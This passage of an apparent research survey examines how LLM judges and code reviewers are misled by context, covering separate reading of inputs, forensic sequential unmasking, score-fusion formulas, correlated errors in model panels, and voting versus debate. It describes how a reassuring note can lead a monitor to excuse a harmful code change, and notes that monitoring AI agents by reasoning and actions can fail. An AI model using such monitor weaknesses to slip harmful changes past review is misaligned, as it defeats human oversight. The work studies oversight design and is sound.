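| Mistral-7B, contradictory documents | 18.1% | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 67.6% | 71.5% | 73.7% |

For Llama, scoring the documents added nothing to reading them separately. The model could evidently extract the answers but struggled when it had to read all the documents at once. On contradictory documents, separate reading alone added 6 points for Mistral, and scoring added another 19. Models that already did well reading all the documents at once gained little or nothing. Mistral improved by about 6 points at most on trivia, and Qwen3-8B fell slightly on the contradictory documents, from 60.8% to 58.6%.

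These gains do not show that the weaker models had been rationalising. A model may fail on ten documents because it loses track of them, without using one to explain away another, and the researchers counted only correct answers. The comparison also combines separate reading with voting, which can itself correct mistakes in individual answers. It does show that separate reading helps most when a model handles the combined input badly, which is consistent with the large differences between models in Lai and Huang's experiment.

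A model that reads documents separately can fail when no single document contains the answer. If one document names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, a model that sees only one of them cannot say where the film's director was born. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 100 questions of this type, each with 20 paragraphs. It scored 14% when it read all 20 together and 12% when it read randomly chosen paragraphs one at a time. Choosing the paragraphs by score raised the one-at-a-time result to 24%. The best result, 30%, came from choosing paragraphs by score and reading them together.

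A piece of evidence can also look irrelevant until another one turns up. *TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) describes a search system for historical archives that postpones some judgements for this reason. Its model accepts, rejects or holds each passage it reviews. At the end, it rereads the held passages alongside the accepted ones and accepts those that the other evidence now supports. A code reviewer could likewise mark a deleted check as unexplained, then return to it after reading the other module.

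### What a reader loses without context

For code, the simplest way to separate the inputs is to delete the written description. Alexopoulos and colleagues report that an automated reviewer then found every flaw that a description had led it to miss. But a reviewer that never sees a description may reject changes that the description would have explained correctly.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured what LLM judges miss when they lack context. In one example, a user asked what it would cost to add a second floor to a house. The system under review had retrieved three passages, but replied that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply approved it all three times. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot. The reply was fluent and suitably cautious,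 and nothing in it revealed the mistake.

The researchers then gave three judges 1,100 claims, with and without the documents the claims came from. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims a judge flags and the share of true claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but scored almost the same without the documents.

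Missing context causes false alarms as well as missed errors. On sentences from news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 80% of the correct sentences as errors when given only the summary and 31% when also given the article. It found slightly fewer of the real errors with the article, so nearly all the benefit came from fewer false alarms.

These false alarms do more harm when a system acts on them. In another experiment, two small models wrote 1,080 responses to requests with checkable requirements, such as a maximum length, and then revised them. A program checked the responses, which met 84% of the requirements before revision. After revision, they met 70% when the feedback came from a judge that had seen only the response, 88% when the judge had also seen the request, and 87% when the models were only told to revise. Feedback from the judge that had seen only the response led the models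 to fix 90 failures but break 331 requirements that they had already met.

That judge had an unusually hard task, because it did not know what the user had asked for. In a follow-up with 300 responses, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the request but removed the requirements on format, length and wording. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. Feedback also made the responses worse when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the uninformed judge.

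However, these experiments measure the losses from withholding context permanently. In Lai and Huang's procedure, the arbiter sees the text at the second step and can still use it to clear up a false alarm. Some losses remain, because a first reader who doesn't know what matters may leave important details out of the report.

More context did not always help Kumar and colleagues' judges either. On the news summaries, giving the judge a correct human-written summary alongside the article raised its false alarm rate from 31% to 70%. The judge seems to have flagged correct sentences because the human summary left out the facts they stated. On questions with only one right answer, a correct reference answer helped. In another test, a judge without the source material flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question with the answer, and 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues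 suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark down anything different, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

When Gemini saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source on average, it found 98% as many errors as with the full text, though with slightly more false alarms. A first reader can therefore work without most of the context, provided it has the material it must check the work against. It can see claims about the work's quality later. In the code example, the first reviewer needs the project's security requirements and the module that is supposed to contain the check. The programmer's note gives a place to look and an assurance about what is there, and the reviewer could receive the location without the assurance.

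### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists face the same problem when they compare traces from a crime scene with samples from a suspect. DNA traces can be ambiguous, especially when they are old or mix material from several people. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read an unclear result as a match. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues (2008) proposed giving analysts information in a fixed order.

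The analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample alone, listing its genetic variants, estimating how many people contributed, and judging how likely it is that the test missed something. The analyst also writes down which variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor, and only then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim. Next, the analyst calculates how common a matching profile would be in the population, and only after that sees any suspect's profile. A separate case manager, who knows the details of the case, decides what to test and keeps irrelevant facts, such as a confession, from the analyst.

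Under this scheme, the analyst may still revise the first interpretation after seeing the suspect's profile, as long as they record the change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argued that this was too permissive, because a record makes a biased change visible but does not prevent it. They proposed a stricter version called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners also record how confident they are in each initial judgement. An examiner can then revise a tentative judgement fairly easily. For a confident judgement, a laboratory might forbid changes or require a second examiner to review them without knowing the first examiner's view. Other options are to cap the number of changes, or to let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

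Confidence plays a similar role here to the thresholds in the arbiter's instructions, with two differences. The forensic examiner can go back to the original trace, whereas Lai and Huang's arbiter has only the witness's report. And when new information contradicts a confident judgement, Dror and colleagues suggest an independent check, while the arbiter accepts the witness's report. A model could follow the forensic version if a conflict triggered a check of the picture by another copy that had not been given the text. It is easier to withhold information from a model than from a person, since a new call contains only what its designers put into it.

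The method addresses evidence that is both relevant and biasing. A DNA examiner needs the suspect's profile, and a radiologist benefits from a patient's history. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes how the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Examiners had used features of Mayfield's print to reinterpret the print from the scene, much as a model might use a caption to reinterpret a picture. Investigators found that this circular reasoning had contributed to the error. According to the paper, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response.

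The argument for sequential unmasking is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. In a published reply to Krane and colleagues, the biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed with the principle but pointed out that nobody knew how often such bias affected DNA results, and that nobody would know whether the new procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues cited studies of bias in other forensic fields. Another commentator, Brent Ostrum, replied that several of those studies had tested students, and that the two with qualified fingerprint examiners had included only five and six people.

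Later evidence shows more clearly that experts are influenced by knowing an earlier conclusion. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes a study of European firearms casework in which a second examiner checked the first one's work. The odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. For example, if informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, uninformed ones would disagree in about 9%. The effect was larger when the first examiner had a higher professional status. This is strong evidence that informed checks are not independent, but disagreement alone does not show which examiner was right.

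Telling people to ignore information works less well than withholding it. *Bias is persistent* cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies, with 8,474 participants, in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even though they had been told to disregard it. But the article also notes that little research has tested ways to reduce bias in forensic psychology. Withholding information is also hard in some settings. In an expanded form of linear sequential unmasking, crime-scene investigators would form a first impression before learning anything about the case, but *Decision-making at the crime scene* points out that it is unclear how to do this in practice.

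## How should separate judgements be combined?

Separate readers' judgements, once recorded, have to be combined into one verdict. Lai and Huang used a second call to the model for this. A fixed formula is the obvious alternative, since a persuasive note cannot change how the formula treats the code's score. But the usual formulas can give very different verdicts on the same scores.

### Averaging, taking the maximum and adding log-odds

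Suppose 10% of changes to a project are harmful. One reader sees only the code and puts the probability of harm at 0.90. Another sees only the programmer's explanation and puts it at 0.10, which is what they would have said before reading anything. The explanation therefore provided no evidence either way, and the combined estimate should stay at 0.90. Averaging the two would give 0.50, which wrongly treats the explanation as evidence against harm.

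Bayes' rule gives that answer. If the two inputs are conditionally independent given whether the change is harmful, then:

logit P(H | E₁, E₂) = logit P(H | E₁) + logit P(H | E₂) − logit P(H)

H is the claim that the change is harmful, E₁ is the code, E₂ is the explanation, and logit P is the log-odds. Each reader's score already includes the prior, so adding the scores counts the prior twice, and the last term subtracts it once. In this case the sum is 2.20 + (−2.20) − (−2.20) = 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90.

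| Code alone | Explanation alone | Average | Maximum | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Giving the code more weight does not solve the problem with averaging. The average in the first row would be 0.90 only if the code had 100% of the weight, and then even an excellent explanation could not lower the score.

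The maximum happens to be right in the first row, but it ignores every judgement except the most alarming one. In the second row, each input raises the odds of harm ninefold, and the maximum doesn't combine these increases. In the third, the explanation is real evidence of safety, but the maximum cannot fall to reflect it. Taking the maximum also increases false alarms. If five independent readers each wrongly flag 5% of sound changes, about 23% of sound changes will be flagged by at least one reader.

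### Poor calibration and shared authorship

The formula needs calibrated scores. A reader is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the changes it scores at 0.90 turn out to be harmful. A reader that gives 0.99 where 0.90 is justified makes the odds eleven times too high. A less obvious error occurs when a reader gives 0.30 whenever its input is uninformative. With a prior of 0.10, the formula treats that 0.30 as evidence of harm and raises the code reader's 0.90 to 0.97. One remedy is to ask the same reader for a score with no input and subtract the log-odds of that baseline from the log-odds of its actual score, as Basavaraj and Chandel did when they measured reliance on text. A team with enough past cases can also check what share of the changes at each score proved harmful.

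A number between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. In *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model follows a written rubric to score possible faults in a signal from 0 to 100. The researchers describe the scores as strength of evidence, not calibrated probabilities. Putting such scores into the formula would give a precise-looking but unjustified answer.

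The formula also fails when one person wrote both inputs. Suppose a comment in the code says the permission check has moved, and the description only repeats it. Each input alone lowers the probability of harm from 0.10 to 0.05, and the formula combines them into 0.02. The answer should still be 0.05, because both inputs rest on one programmer's belief. Researchers have proposed monitoring AI agents by scoring their stated reasoning and their actions separately, but an agent's reasoning and actions also come from a single source.

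Overlap can push the answer the other way. In the earlier example of the deleted check, counting the deletion twice gave 84% instead of the correct 39%. The average of the two separate scores is 43%, which is close to the right answer only by luck. If the independent test replaces the note, the average is 27%, but the right answer is 6%. Both right answers come from counting such notes and tests only among deletions, as before.

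### How anomaly detectors put scores on one scale

Engineers who build anomaly detectors face a similar problem, because their detectors produce scores in unrelated units. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, combined five scores for photographs of products, covering texture, overall composition and the number of parts. They divided each score by its 99th percentile on normal images, so that 1 means "about as odd as normal items ever get". Then they combined the five with a p-norm:

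S = (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₅ᵖ)^(1/p)

The p-norm of the scores equals their sum when p = 1 and approaches their maximum as p grows. The researchers used p = 6. Suppose one product scores 1.5 on one detector and 0.5 on the other four, and another scores 0.8 on all five. The sum ranks the second as more suspicious, at 4.0 against 3.5. The p-norm with p = 6 ranks the first as more suspicious, at 1.50 against 1.05, because it gives the single high score much more weight than the four low ones.

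The p-norm ranked a defective item above a normal one 92.5% of the time (its AUROC), compared with 90.6% for the sum and 89.0% for a maximum based on ranks. The gain over the sum was small, and choosing the right detectors mattered more. On a second set of products with only surface defects, combining two detectors scored 99.1%, while combining all five scored 78.4%.

The choice of scale can matter a great deal. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of intrusion in computer logs, scoring each file or process on its attributes, its place in the system and its interactions. They replaced each score with its percentile among harmless examples, and the system detected 13 of 14 attacks. When they instead used robust scaling, which typically subtracts the median and divides by the spread, some scores became so large that they outweighed the rest, and the system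 detected one attack and raised 144 false alarms.

Using percentiles and a vote among seven ways of combining the three scores, the system averaged 24.8 correct detections and 6.2 false alarms per dataset. The next-best system averaged 7.2 correct detections and 136.5 false alarms. Better detectors account for some of that gap. But combining scores does not guarantee improvement. Simply adding the scores of two existing systems produced an average of about 8 correct detections and 257 false alarms. Kang and colleagues found the same with signals over time. An average of three simple detectors scored 43.1 on a measure of accuracy, while one of the three scored 53.2 on its own.

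Calibrating on normal examples estimates only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often harmless changes look as odd as the one being judged. Suppose a change looks odder than 99% of harmless ones. If 40% of harmful changes look that odd, the ratio is 40, and a prior probability of harm of 0.10 rises to 0.82. If only 2% do, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 0.18. The percentile is the same in both cases, so converting scores to percentiles puts them on a common scale but doesn't provide the likelihood ratios used in the log-odds formula.

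No rule for combining separate scores can detect a contradiction that exists only between the inputs. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EviRef*, met this problem in photographs of ropes whose labels must name the right colour. A red rope and a label that says "blue" are each normal, but the combination is an anomaly. Their three visual scores reached an AUROC of between 71.5% and 81.8% separately, and 88.9% when standardised and added. They then read the colour word, compared it with the rope and added a score for the mismatch, which raised the overall AUROC to 92.1%. All of the improvement came from the rope images, which were a tenth of the tasks, so AUROC on those images rose by about 32 points. A code reviewer can make the equivalent comparison by opening the module that the note names.

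None of these experiments tests rationalisation. Their inputs are measurements of an object or a computer system, and none of them gives a reason to explain away an anomaly in another.

### Judgements that share their errors

A team might also ask several models, or the same model several times, and average the answers. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If n judgements each have an error variance of σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

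σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging five independent judgements (ρ = 0) reduces the variance to 0.2σ². If the correlation is 0.6, averaging five judgements reduces it only to 0.68σ², and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 0.6σ². Averaging also does not reduce a bias that pushes every judge the same way on every case.

The formula can be rearranged to give the number of independent judgements that a panel is worth, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent judges. Kohli measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), using nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached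 about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Some of those shared errors may be defensible. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But the same pattern appears on questions with clearer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

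Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, whereas halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%. In tests that read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, shared acceptance rose slightly,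 from 8.4% to 8.9%. It may also be hard to find models that are both accurate and independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

Correlations between pairs of models don't fully describe how a panel errs. For example, two panels of three models might each answer four questions. In the first panel, all three models miss the first question, and each misses one other question alone. In the second, a different pair misses each of the first three questions, and all three models get the fourth right. Every model in both panels is wrong half the time, and the errors of every pair have zero correlation, yet a majority vote scores 75% in the first panel and 25% in the second.

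In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often every model fails on the same problem. That rate limits the accuracy of any method that selects one of the models' answers. In a test of 67 models, all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it represents only 17 problems.

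### Repeating a joint reading

Running one model several times on the same combined input is the weakest kind of panel. Every run gets the same code and the same reassuring note, and only the random choice of words differs. Averaging the results reduces the random error but leaves any error caused by the note or the model's own habits.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. Suppose that a model excuses a harmful deletion in 70% of joint readings. A majority of five runs will excuse it 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 runs 98% of the time. If the model excused it in only 30% of readings, voting would help, reducing those figures to 16% and 2%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting amplified wrong answers on hard science questions.

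Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was still somewhat correlated with correctness, both in this model and in the two smaller ones tested.

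Longer reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two models with their own reasoning mode switched on and off. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to a question matched rose in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on four-option science questions, it rose from 61% to 74%, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Voting did not become less useful overall, because the models also got fewer questions wrong. When votes were weighted by various signs of confidence, none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model reliably beat a plain majority.

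These experiments show that a model can write many different arguments and keep making the same mistake. They used questions with a single input, so they do not show how often a model would explain away the same anomaly on repeated readings. Letting later runs read earlier ones would probably make repeated mistakes more common. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that errors in a model's context continue to distort its reasoning even after an explicit signal that they are errors.

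Separate reading removes the note from the code reader's context, but two copies of one model still share its blind spots. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, tested whether a panel of different models does better than copies of one. They took questions on which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had changed its answer partway through its reasoning, and gave them to panels of three models that could not see either answer. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, a panel of three different models got 54% and 55% right, while three fresh runs of Qwen3-8B got 19% and 25%. On a set of narrative puzzles, the gap was under 5 percentage points. The comparison favours the mixed panel, because it included at least one much larger model and the questions were hard for Qwen3-8B. Each set had only a few dozen such questions.

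### Voting or discussion

*Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that when models discuss a question before voting, the discussion adds little by itself and nearly all of the benefit comes from the vote. In its mathematical model, each participant moves towards the answers it sees but can't tell which are right. If 60% of the group's belief starts on the correct answer, a discussion may raise or lower that share, but the expected share stays at 60%. This kind of process is called a martingale.

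The result depends on participants being unable to recognise a good answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the expected share of correct answers rises if participants give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with correctness. More varied initial answers also help, because someone is more likely to propose the right one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory in which one good response can raise the whole group's accuracy. In experiments, *When Debate Helps* (2026) found larger gains where the initial answers left more room for improvement.

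So the dispute is mainly about whether models can tell which of the other models is right, and confidence is a doubtful guide when a reassuring note has made every reader confident. Discussion also ends the separation between readers, because once the code reader has seen the other reader's account of the note, its next judgement draws on both the code and the note. Recording and counting the first judgements before any discussion preserves them, as in sequential unmasking.

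Shen and Yao compared the approaches across seven sets of questions. One method consulted different models only when the base model had changed its answer, had each model answer without seeing the others' answers, and then counted votes. Its average accuracy was 73.8% with one base model and 75.0% with another. When models could read one another's answers and revise their own before voting, accuracy was 72.6% and 74.0%. When the base model chose among the answers, it was 71.5% and 72.9%. The differences are small, and the methods differed in other ways, including when they called on the other models.

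A follow-up shows more directly that reading another model's argument can impair a reviewer's judgement. The three outside models read Qwen3-8B's reasoning for its earlier and later answers and chose between them, instead of solving the disputed questions themselves. They picked the later answer, which had the longer argument, more than 90% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, they chose it 6% of the time on narrative puzzles and 27% on a test of general knowledge, though each figure seems to come from fewer than 20 questions. Replacing the arguments with summaries of equal length made the reviewers favour the later answer less. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 50% on the puzzles but fell from 73% to 65% on the knowledge test.
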